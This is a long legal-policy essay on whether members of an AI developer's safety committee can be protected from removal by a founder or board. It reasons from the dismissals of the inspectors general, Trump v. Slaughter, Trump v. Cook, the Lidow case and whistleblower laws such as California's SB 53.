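On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office emailed the inspectors general. The emails ended their jobs immediately "due to changing priorities", CBS News reported in *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. Their agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the lawsuit that followed.

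Hannibal Ware, who chaired the council of inspectors general and was among those dismissed, replied that the emails were not legally sufficient. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked Trump for the missing notice and reasons, but he had not answered eight months later.

Eight of the inspectors general sued on 12 February, asking for reinstatement and back pay. Two days later they asked for an emergency order, which Judge Ana Reyes of the federal trial court in Washington refused the same day. According to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al*, the government argued that the law did not make the president wait 30 days after notifying Congress. This argument is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires notice "not later than 30 days before the removal". The government's more serious argument was that the constitution gives the president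 control over executive officials, and that Congress cannot limit his power to dismiss them.

Reyes heard full argument in March and ruled on 24 September. By then Trump had nominated successors for several of the posts, and the Senate had confirmed one, at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

### Why the judge refused reinstatement

Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the Act, but she did not make a final decision on the claims because the Supreme Court was about to rule on the president's removal powers. She also refused to order reinstatement. A court normally orders this only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or a later judgment cannot put right.

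She reasoned that the Act gave the inspectors general no right to keep their jobs, only a right to 30 more days in them. Even if the notice rule was constitutional, she wrote, their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). A court could compensate them for lost pay.

Reinstating the inspectors general would also have achieved little, because Trump could have sent Congress a proper notice and removed them again 30 days later. In March, Reyes had asked the parties how the public would benefit if the inspectors general returned for only a month and spent it on leave.

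The plaintiffs could also point to the harm to their offices, which had lost their leaders in the middle of investigations. Reyes thought any such harm was to the institution, and doubted that it could entitle an individual to reinstatement. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach", according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025).

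This reasoning is weakest on leave, because the Act forbids the president to suspend an inspector general during the notice period without a specific finding. The rest is harder to fault as a reading of the precedents. FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* reported that Reyes said the plaintiffs had made "compelling arguments" for reinstatement, but that settled case law required her to look for irreparable harm.

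The result weakens the case for protecting a safety committee with a short notice period. The shorter the period, the less a member loses when the company ignores it, and the less likely a court is to step in. For-cause protection during a four-year term would give a member more to lose, and the company could not fix an unlawful removal just by sending notice.

### After the Supreme Court's decisions

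Reyes put the rest of the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled. In June 2026, the Court ended for-cause protection at the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* and upheld it for Federal Reserve governors on the same day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The Court did not decide in either case whether Congress can require the president to give notice before removing an inspector general.

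The government will probably argue that *Slaughter* supports its position. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, had already argued in Lawfare (2025) that the notice requirement was probably unconstitutional. The inspectors general can answer that a 30-day wait restricts the president far less than a rule requiring cause for removal. A law on safety committees would avoid this dispute if it restricted only the company and its owners, because shareholders have no constitutional power over executive officials.

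In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to prepare their requests for final judgment and to arrange a conference for late August. The Clearinghouse's record that month showed no relief for the plaintiffs, and the court does not appear to have awarded them back pay since. Nearly two years after the emails, the government seems to have faced no consequence for breaking the notice rule other than the legal work.

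A dismissed prosecutor with stronger rights did better. In October 2026 another federal judge ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully dismissed Maurene Comey without giving a reason. The Civil Service Reform Act protected her, and the judge reinstated her retroactively with back pay, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. But the pay covered only the months until she accepted another job, and the ruling did not return her to work as a prosecutor.

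Trump kept most of the vacant posts empty for more than eight months, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank. He also replaced the acting inspector general at the Education Department, René Rocque, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts. By August 2026 he was giving permanent posts to political allies. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (2026), a press article that Rep. Huffman's office reposted, reports that one of them, a former Republican congressman, was publicly praising Trump and attacking California's Democratic governor.

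Goldsmith had expected the limits on replacements to be the part of the 2022 law with real force. But they apply only to temporary successors, so a president whose party controls the Senate can avoid them by nominating permanent ones. For the same reason, a law protecting safety committee members would need its own rule on replacements.

### If a court could have enforced the wait

If the Act had made removal without notice ineffective, and had required courts to restore an inspector general until a full notice period had passed, the emails of 24 January would not have removed anyone. If Trump had sent proper notices that day, the inspectors general would have stayed until at least 23 February. If he had sent the emails and given proper notice only when Reyes first heard the case on 14 February, they would have stayed until 16 March, so ignoring the rule would have prolonged their service.

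The president would also have had to write roughly 17 separate explanations, and "changing priorities" would not have been an adequate reason in any of them. Congress could have spent the month asking which investigations were open and who would take them over. The inspectors general could have finished some reports and handed over the others properly.

Even if the waiting period had been enforceable, Trump could have removed all of these inspectors general by the end of March. The wait would have made the dismissals slower and more public, but he would still have had the final say. He might have spared a few whose dismissal was awkward to explain, but that is a guess, and senators from his own party had shown little willingness to do more than ask for the paperwork.

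### Who would receive a committee member's notice?

Notice is useful only if the recipient can act on it. Congress can hold hearings, withhold money and refuse to confirm successors. In 1981, before the 30-day rule existed, Ronald Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general then in office. Members of both parties protested, and he renominated five of them. Presidents then left inspectors general in place at changes of administration until 2025. The political pressure in 1981 protected inspectors general better than the 2022 amendment did against Trump.

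A committee member may have no outside body of this kind. Requiring notice to the company's shareholders would do little to protect the member from a founder with 60% of the votes. The other shareholders could complain but not outvote her, and many of them might want the model released too. A listed company must disclose a director's removal, but only after it happens.

The notice should therefore go to a regulator as well as the public. The FRONTIER Act's proposed Under Secretary of Commerce is one candidate, though that official would work for a president who might want faster releases. Sending a copy to the attorney general of the company's home state would reduce dependence on one administration. At OpenAI, the parties could add the dismissal of a committee member to the events that already require notice to California's attorney general.

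### A 30-day rule for the founder

Under a notice-and-reasons rule for safety committees, anyone who wanted to remove a member would first have to give reasons specific to that member. The company would publish the reasons and send a copy to the regulator. For the next 30 days, the member would keep their post, vote and access to test results. The rule would apply both when the board removes a member from the committee and when shareholders remove a member from the board.

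Suppose the three members vote on 1 March to delay a model for ten weeks of testing. The founder sends her notices the same day, writing that the company will lose its lead because of the delay. The notices are valid because this reason is honest and specific. On 31 March she removes all three members by written consent, and their successors approve the model the next day, nearly six weeks before the tests would have ended. If the tests had taken only three weeks, the members would have finished them before being removed.

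During the month, the regulator could also read the members' objections and use whatever powers it had to stop the release. Customers and staff could ask questions. The founder would also have to consider the risk of a later lawsuit. If the model caused harm, her letter would be evidence that she had dismissed the people who wanted more tests. That risk might deter her more than public criticism.

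She could use up the notice period early by sending notices while the model was still in training. The law could prevent this by restarting the 30 days whenever the committee votes to delay a model. She could also offer to withdraw a notice in return for a favourable vote. That would be harder to stop, though a sudden change of mind after a published notice would look suspicious.

A 90-day notice period would protect longer tests. But a two-year period would be close to a two-year term with for-cause protection, and shareholders would object to it for the same reasons. A short period is attractive because the founder keeps her full power of removal and has to tolerate an incompetent member for only a month. She would also have a weaker claim that the law had taken her property.

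When a company has thousands of shareholders, the stated reasons for a removal are less informative, because the investor who proposes it can explain why but the people who vote for it may have other motives. For removals by the board, the rules for inspectors general at agencies run by boards offer a better model. Two-thirds of the board must agree in writing, and the Postal Service's inspector general can be removed only for cause and by seven of the nine governors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2020). On a developer's nine-member board, a two-thirds rule would require six votes, so five directors loyal to the founder could not remove a committee member on their own. The founder could still replace the other four directors unless something else protected them.

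The remedy needs the most careful drafting. A dismissed committee member could argue irreparable harm more strongly than the inspectors general could, because a developer can release a model within 30 days and cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. But that harm would fall mainly on the public, and a judge who followed Reyes might say that it gave the member no personal right to return. The law should therefore require courts to reinstate the member without proof of irreparable harm, and let the regulator sue as well.

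Even a prompt lawsuit might be too slow if the founder removed the members and released the model on the same day. The law could forbid the release until 30 days after a valid notice, whether or not the members were still in their posts. This would be similar to the release condition suggested for California.

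## The Supreme Court ends removal protection at the Federal Trade Commission

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The decision protects the president's control of the executive branch. Shareholders have no such power, though a founder who wanted to get rid of her safety committee might cite the decision anyway. The decision could affect a safety committee if Congress let government officials appoint its members or gave it power over other companies.

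### Humphrey's Executor and the independent agency

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to police unfair competition. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and the statute let the president remove one early only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Roughly, these mean doing the job badly, not doing it, and abusing it. Disagreeing with the president was not a ground for removal, so a new president normally had to wait for seats to fall vacant. A safety committee law would also combine fixed terms with protection from removal without cause.

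President Franklin Roosevelt wanted an FTC that would support his New Deal, so in 1933 he dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without accusing him of any of the three faults. Humphrey died before the courts ruled on the case. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the dismissal was unlawful, which let his heirs claim his unpaid salary.

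Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because the president controls the people who carry out the laws. To protect Humphrey, the Court had to distinguish the FTC from that case, and it held that the commission exercised "no part of the executive power", since its work resembled that of a legislature and a court. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

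### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned. A federal trial judge followed *Humphrey's Executor* and ordered officials to let Slaughter do her job. The Supreme Court suspended that order in September 2025, which kept her out of office while it considered the case.

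In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. The framers considered and rejected an executive council, partly so that people would know whom to blame when the government failed. A president cannot carry out the laws alone, and Roberts reasoned that a president can answer for subordinates only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also relied on a debate in 1789, when Congress was setting up the first government departments. In his reading, its members accepted that the removal power comes from the Constitution itself, so later Congresses cannot reduce it.

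The FTC writes binding rules for businesses, judges alleged violations in its own hearings and sues companies in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power," Roberts wrote. The commissioners were therefore using the president's power, and the president could dismiss them at will.

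Slaughter had argued that Congress may set reasonable limits on removal. Roberts replied that this would let Congress take control of the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department as well.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, answered that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She thought the founders had disagreed about removal and that elected politicians should decide how much independence an agency needs. She predicted that "chaos will follow," the ABA Journal reported.

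She was right that the decision leaves a lot unsettled. Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power and left open whether judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court can keep their protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that he did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official, and that his reasoning might also apply to the civil service. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) called his definition of executive power as expansive as one could imagine.

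### Why the Federal Reserve was different

In August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Governors serve for 14 years unless the president removes them "for cause", a term the statute does not define. Trump cited allegations, which Cook denied, that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. No president had fired a governor in the bank's 111-year history, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

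On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay in office while the lower courts decided her case. The majority rejected the government's argument that only the president could judge whether he had cause, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains. The majority also rejected the government's view that any concern about a governor's conduct or competence was cause, and Cook's view that only faults like those in the FTC's statute were. Whether misconduct is cause depends partly on how serious it is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

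The majority did not decide whether the mortgage allegations met that standard. Cook won this stage because an official with a fixed term is entitled to notice and a hearing before removal, and Trump had not given her a proper chance to reply. An exchange of documents might have been enough. The ruling lets Trump try again if he follows the right procedure, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he said that day he would act immediately to remove her.

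Roberts justified the Federal Reserve's protection by comparing the Fed to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private investors owned most of the banks' shares, and the president could appoint at most a fifth of the directors. Roberts concluded that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy and that the Fed continues their approach.

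Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* criticised this history as superficial. The exception is also hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*, because the Federal Reserve writes rules for banks and punishes those that break them, much as the FTC does with other businesses. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

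A federal AI commission could hardly claim the same exception, since nothing like it existed in the 1790s. The early banks would also be a poor model for a safety committee because their directors, though independent of the president, answered mainly to private shareholders, whom a safety committee may need to resist.

The rules the Court applied to Cook are more useful. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* quotes Roberts's test of whether the alleged cause shows "an unfitness for the place" or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. Suppose the founder is angry about a delay and hires investigators, who find that a committee member overstated his income on a loan application eight years ago. Under rules like Cook's, the founder would have to show him the evidence and let him reply before removing him. A court could then ask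 what the loan has to do with testing models, and could keep him in his post if he seemed likely to win.

A safety committee law should expressly give courts that last power. In *Cook*, the majority justified that power partly by the Federal Reserve's need for independence, which a company could not claim. In an earlier dispute over members of two other agencies, the Court kept the dismissed members out of office during their lawsuits, reasoning that the government risked more by letting them exercise executive power than they did by waiting. The founder would argue that her company also risked more than the member did, because a wrongly blocked release could cost it billions of dollars.

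### Shareholders do not hold executive power

The founder could argue that she is in the same position as the president, because her votes put the directors in office, people hold her responsible for the company's results, and she cannot run it with people she cannot dismiss. Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with officials "with whom he cannot work". The founder would object to a legislature doing the same to her.

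This is a reasonable argument to make to a legislature, but it is not a constitutional one. Article II gives executive power to the president, and Congress cannot change that by statute. Shareholders get their power to remove directors from state corporation statutes, which legislatures can amend, and Delaware's statute already limits that power at companies with classified boards. Directors are also not the founder's deputies, because the board normally runs the company. She might still claim that the law took her property or broke her contract, but *Slaughter* would not help her with either.

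Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to dismiss officials so that they answer to him and he can answer to the people. That reasoning also doesn't apply to the founder, because the people whom a dangerous model might harm can't vote her out. She answers at most to her fellow shareholders, and with 60% of the votes she can usually ignore them.

Article II does not limit the states either. Delaware could protect the committee's members from removal, or even appoint some of them, without conflicting with *Slaughter*, though the state's own constitution might impose limits.

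Congress can therefore now give members of a private safety committee more protection than the heads of a federal AI regulator. If it created an AI commission on the FTC's model, the president could dismiss the commissioners the day they voted to block a release. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. That might restrain an agency the president had filled with allies. But it would be a poor safeguard at an agency that has to act to stop a dangerous model, because the president could disable the agency by dismissing members and leaving their seats empty.

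### A committee that judges only its own company's models

Suppose a federal statute requires every large AI developer to have a safety committee that can stop its models. The company appoints three members to four-year terms, and nobody can remove them early without cause. The founder would quote Roberts's definition of executive power and argue that the committee executes a congressional mandate against her company, a private party.

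Roberts was describing agencies, and this committee is part of the company. Companies often have to apply federal law to themselves. An audit committee hires the auditor because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires it to, but that does not let the U.S. president dismiss the committee's members. A closer example is the institutional review board at a hospital or university. Federal rules require many experiments on people to have the board's approval, and the institution can choose the board's members. If the board rejects a study, the institution's officials cannot approve it. A safety committee would have much the same power over a model.

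Roberts also accepted that Congress can create organisations without giving them executive power. His examples included the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University, both of which have charters from Congress.

Such a committee should therefore be lawful as long as it controls only its own company's decisions. Congress would create a problem if it also let the committee fine the company, sue it on behalf of the United States, or issue binding rules on what the statute means. Those powers look like the ones that led the Court to end removal protection at the FTC. A committee that discovered a violation should report it to an agency and let the agency decide whether to sue.

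### A committee with government-appointed members

If Congress did not trust the founder to choose the people who judge her models, it could let the Secretary of Commerce appoint all three committee members. They would then more closely resemble the members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress set up the board as a private nonprofit corporation and declared that it was not a government agency. The SEC appointed its five members and could remove them only for serious faults, such as wilfully abusing their authority. The board inspected a small Nevada accounting firm, criticised its work and opened an investigation. The firm sued, along with the Free Enterprise Fund, an advocacy group it belonged to, arguing that the board's structure was unconstitutional.

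In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), both sides agreed that the accounting board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, regardless of what the Act called it. They relied on *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which the Supreme Court treated the railway company Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it by a special law to pursue government aims, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The accounting board met the same conditions.

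The Court ruled five to four against the board's structure. It assumed, as everyone in the case had accepted, that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. If he opposed something the board did, he could not dismiss its members himself, and he could not dismiss the commissioners just for refusing to dismiss them. The Court held that these two layers of protection left him with too little control.

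The accounting firm gained little from winning. The Court left the board and its powers in place and struck down only the rule that protected its members from removal, so the SEC could now dismiss them at will. If a founder won a similar case, the Secretary of Commerce would have the power to dismiss her committee, and the founder would have to persuade the Secretary to use it.

A defender of the committee could reply that it has only one layer of protection, because the president can dismiss the Secretary at will. Before *Slaughter*, the Court allowed one layer for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. That exception came mainly from *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), which concerned a prosecutor appointed to investigate a government official. Deciding whether some of the world's most powerful models may go on sale is not obviously a limited duty,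 and the exception is now in doubt. If the members are inferior officers, the Constitution also lets only the president, a court or the head of a department appoint them, which rules out the Under Secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

Congress would run less risk if the government appointed only a minority of the committee. When Congress set up the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it let the president appoint three of the fifteen directors and let shareholders choose the other twelve. A committee with one government appointee among five members would probably count as private under *Lebron*. But a court might treat the appointee as a federal officer, especially if that person could block a release alone. It would be safer to let the company choose all the members from people who meet qualifications set by law, and perhaps let an agency object to a nominee.

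### A committee that can bind other companies

Small developers may struggle to find three qualified people for their own committee. Congress could instead create one industry body to set testing standards and judge each company's models. That body might include the founder's competitors, who would profit if it delayed her release.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which larger coal producers and a majority of miners could fix hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which boards of producers proposed coal prices but a federal commission made the final decision. Private bodies can therefore help regulate an industry as long as a government agency keeps control, though courts still disagree about how much control is enough.

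The leading recent example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates stockbrokers. Most brokers that deal with the public must belong to it, and the SEC approves its rules and can review its penalties. FINRA tried to expel a Utah broker, Alpine Securities, in a fast-track proceeding. Expulsion could have closed the business before the SEC reviewed the decision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time to seek review had passed, because expulsion without prior government review was probably unconstitutional. The court let the proceeding continue and did not decide whether FINRA is part of the government. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

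In 2020 Congress created a similar private authority for horse racing, supervised by the FTC. The authority writes and enforces rules on doping and racetrack safety. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held the law invalid in 2022 because the FTC could approve or reject the authority's rules but not change them. Congress quickly gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the same court accepted the revised rulemaking system but still objected to the authority's power to investigate racehorse owners and trainers and take them to court. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St. Louis rejected similar challenges. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the courts to reconsider them in light of its new decision on telephone subsidies. That left the law's validity unsettled, though later rulings may have narrowed the disagreement among the courts.

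These cases are about who supervises a private body, and they don't require the president to be able to dismiss its members. An industry body for AI safety could therefore probably give its members fixed terms and for-cause protection if the government did not appoint most of them. An agency would need the power to change the body's standards and to review its decisions quickly. If the body blocked a small developer's only product for six months, and no official could review the case until the company had run out of money, the developer could argue that it was in Alpine's position. A ten-day hold followed by automatic review would be easier to defend.

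But the president could dismiss the head of the reviewing agency at will. If he wanted the model released, the agency could overrule the industry body the same week, without anyone removing any of the body's members.

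## A chief executive says he was removed for whistleblowing: Lidow v. Superior Court

A legislature could leave boards and shareholders free to remove safety committee members, but penalise a company that removed a member for giving a warning. Many American employees already have this kind of protection. In 2012 a California court let the former chief executive of a Delaware company claim it too, although Delaware law would have barred his lawsuit. But retaliation laws mostly protect employees who report something unlawful, and a committee member may be an outside director who only thinks a model needs more tests.

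### The dispute at International Rectifier

International Rectifier made semiconductors in El Segundo, near Los Angeles. Alexander Lidow, whose father had founded the company, joined it in 1977 and became its sole chief executive in 1999. He had no written employment contract, and the bylaws let the board remove any officer at any time "with or without cause".

In early 2007 the company began investigating its accounts in Japan. A law firm ran the investigation under the oversight of the audit committee, which included every director except Lidow and his father. The California Court of Appeal, in *Lidow v. Super. Ct* (2012), set out Lidow's version of events without deciding whether it was true. He claimed that the investigators had physically intimidated Japanese employees and lied to them. He flew to Japan, objected to these methods and criticised the committee's oversight. He also complained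 that the firm had a conflict of interest because it was defending the company against a shareholder lawsuit over the same accounts.

The firm's report then implicated Lidow in the irregularities, a finding he called pure conjecture. The board put him on paid leave in August 2007. In October he resigned as chief executive and director, after his lawyers heard that the company would dismiss him if he didn't. About 18 months later he sued for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a claim California allows when an employer's reason for a dismissal harms the public.

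Lidow was the executive, and he blamed the directors who were overseeing the investigation. An executive could bring the same kind of claim against a developer whose safety committee had forced him out for obstructing its work.

### Why California law applied

International Rectifier argued that, under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law governed the removal of a Delaware company's chief executive. Under that law, it said, a chief executive serves at the board's pleasure and cannot sue for wrongful termination unless a specific statute allows it. The trial court agreed, but the Court of Appeal reversed its decision in May 2012.

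The appeal court accepted that removing a chief executive for poor results is an internal matter. But it treated removal for complaining about "possible illegal or harmful activity" differently, because California has a vital interest in protecting people who speak out about such activity. The court compared two earlier California cases. In one, judges applied California law to insider trading by a Delaware company's directors and officers, because California's securities laws protect the public. In the other, a dispute over unpaid dividends, judges applied the law of Illinois, where the company was incorporated.

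The court let Lidow's claim proceed without deciding whether the company had retaliated against him. The company said it had legitimate reasons for his departure. But three directors had declared that they removed him partly because he seemed insufficiently supportive of the investigation, and Lidow said members of the audit committee had admitted finding his complaints obstructive. The court considered this direct evidence of retaliation, strong enough for the claim to go to trial.

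In *Campbell v. Loew's*, by contrast, a Delaware judge thought a director's deliberate obstruction might help to justify removal. If the founder's letter called a committee member obstructive, it could help the founder show cause in Delaware but count against the founder in a California retaliation case.

### How far the ruling reaches

*Lidow* covers an officer whom the board removes, but probably not a director whom shareholders vote out. The court agreed with the Delaware Supreme Court that shareholders' voting rights are internal affairs, and it quoted a list of them that includes electing directors. In an unpublished part of the opinion, it left open whether an officer who isn't an employee can sue for wrongful termination. There was evidence that Lidow was both an officer and an employee. An outside director who had never worked for the company would have a weaker claim.

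Lawyers drew different lessons from the case. *California Court Distinguishes Delaware's VantagePoint Opinion* (California Corporate & Securities Law, 2012) presented it as a warning to anyone who thought Delaware had settled the matter. *California Court Acknowledges “Quasi-California Corporation” Decision* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) described it as the first sign that California's courts would not enforce section 2115, which imposes some of the state's rules on companies incorporated elsewhere. These readings are compatible, because California can protect an officer from retaliation without controlling how shareholders vote.

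Later cases have added little, and no reported decision appears to extend *Lidow* to a director removed by shareholders. In *Colaco v. Cavotec SA* (2018), another panel of the California Court of Appeal applied California law to a former officer of a Delaware company. But that case was about money withheld from the company, and the officer's employment contract had a clause choosing California law, as California Corporate & Securities Law's *California Court Applies California Law To Officer Of Delaware Corporation* (2018) explains. A developer could put a similar clause in the contracts of committee members who are employees or consultants.

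### How a retaliation claim works

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *§ 1514A* (2022), protects an employee who reports what he reasonably believes is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, fraud on shareholders, or a breach of SEC rules. He can report it to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The company may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass him for the report.

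The leading case concerns Trevor Murray, who wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. His job somewhat resembled a committee member's, because SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own independent views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to write reports that suited their business. The supervisor told him not to alienate the traders. UBS dismissed Murray about a month after his second complaint, despite a strong recent performance review.

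Murray had to prove that his complaints were a contributing factor in his dismissal. If he did, UBS could still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). An employer that treats someone worse because of a report breaks the law even if it bears them no ill will.

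This matters for a safety committee because the founder may like the member she removes. She might sincerely call the member a fine scientist whose warnings cost too much money, but under *Murray* her lack of malice would be no defence.

Murray then lost his award a second time. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three judges held that a complaint must actually help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower. The complaint affects how the company handles the dismissal but may play no part in the decision to dismiss.

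The ruling cancelled a jury award of $903,300 and $1.77 million for legal bills, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Murray argued that it would stop employees from relying on close timing and on what the employer knew, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear his case again in November 2025, leaving him with no award nearly 14 years after his dismissal (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025).

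The employer's defence can succeed even when the employee did blow the whistle. Proskauer's *California Federal Court Grants Employer Summary Judgment Despite Protected Whistleblowing* (2026) describes a compliance analyst at Pfizer who reported suspected illegal activity and later lost his job. Pfizer said it had dismissed him for poor performance, and won without a trial. A founder who expected a lawsuit could start recording a committee member's missed meetings and late replies well before removing her.

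### Outside directors and shareholders

Section 806 protects "an employee". In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this includes employees of private contractors working for a listed company, so the section might cover a scientist whose laboratory tests a developer's models. It probably doesn't cover an outside director, because courts usually decide who is an employee by looking at how much the company controls the person's work, and directors supervise the company.

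A shareholder who votes for a removal is unlikely to be liable either. Section 806 applies to the company and its officers, employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents, but does not mention shareholders. If the founder is also chief executive, she could be liable for ordering staff to cancel a scientist's contract. Her vote is harder to challenge because she casts it on her own behalf as an owner. The company could also argue that it dismissed nobody, because the shareholders made the decision.

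Congress could pass a new whistleblower law that names committee members and the shareholders who remove them. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* sets out who is protected under each of the many existing federal laws.

### What the AI laws add

California's SB 53 protects some reports about danger even if nobody has broken the law. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, who can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or internal compliance officers, among others, according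 to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* (2025).

The Act sets a high bar for "catastrophic" risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

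According to CalMatters, large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company, and an employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees. The employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and send its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An outside director on the safety committee would therefore receive employees' warnings without the same protection if she acted on them. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticised the Act but welcomed its reporting channel and its duty to tell employees their rights.

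Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Neither chamber appears to have passed it, so it will probably lapse with the other pending bills in January.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects more kinds of people. Article 4 covers members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory body, "including non-executive members", as well as contractors and shareholders. The whistleblower must report a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields, such as product safety, but a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules. The EU's AI Act extends the same protection to people who report that a company has broken that Act.

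The directive defines retaliation broadly and doesn't limit it to acts by an employer, so a court might apply it to a shareholder's vote, although that argument seems untested. The directive would mainly help directors of European companies, and a director of a Delaware company in San Francisco could rarely rely on it.

| Law | Who is protected | What the person must report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
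| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Employees of listed companies and their contractors | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses and legal fees |
| California's public-policy claim, as in *Lidow* | Employees, and perhaps officers who are not employees | Illegal or seriously harmful conduct | Damages |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for safety risks | A catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act | Temporary court orders and legal fees |
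| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Employees and independent contractors | A violation of federal law or an unaddressed danger | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders and directors, including non-executives | A breach of EU law in a listed field | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |

### A vote that reports nothing unlawful

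Suppose a virologist joins the founder's board as an outside director and spends two days a month on the safety committee. The company is publicly listed, incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. Its new model can guide a student through four of the six steps needed to grow a dangerous virus, and the company's published safety plan allows release at that level. She thinks the tests were too easy, so she asks for six more weeks and casts the deciding vote against release. She doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The next morning the founder signs a written consent removing her and elects a replacement, who votes to release the model.

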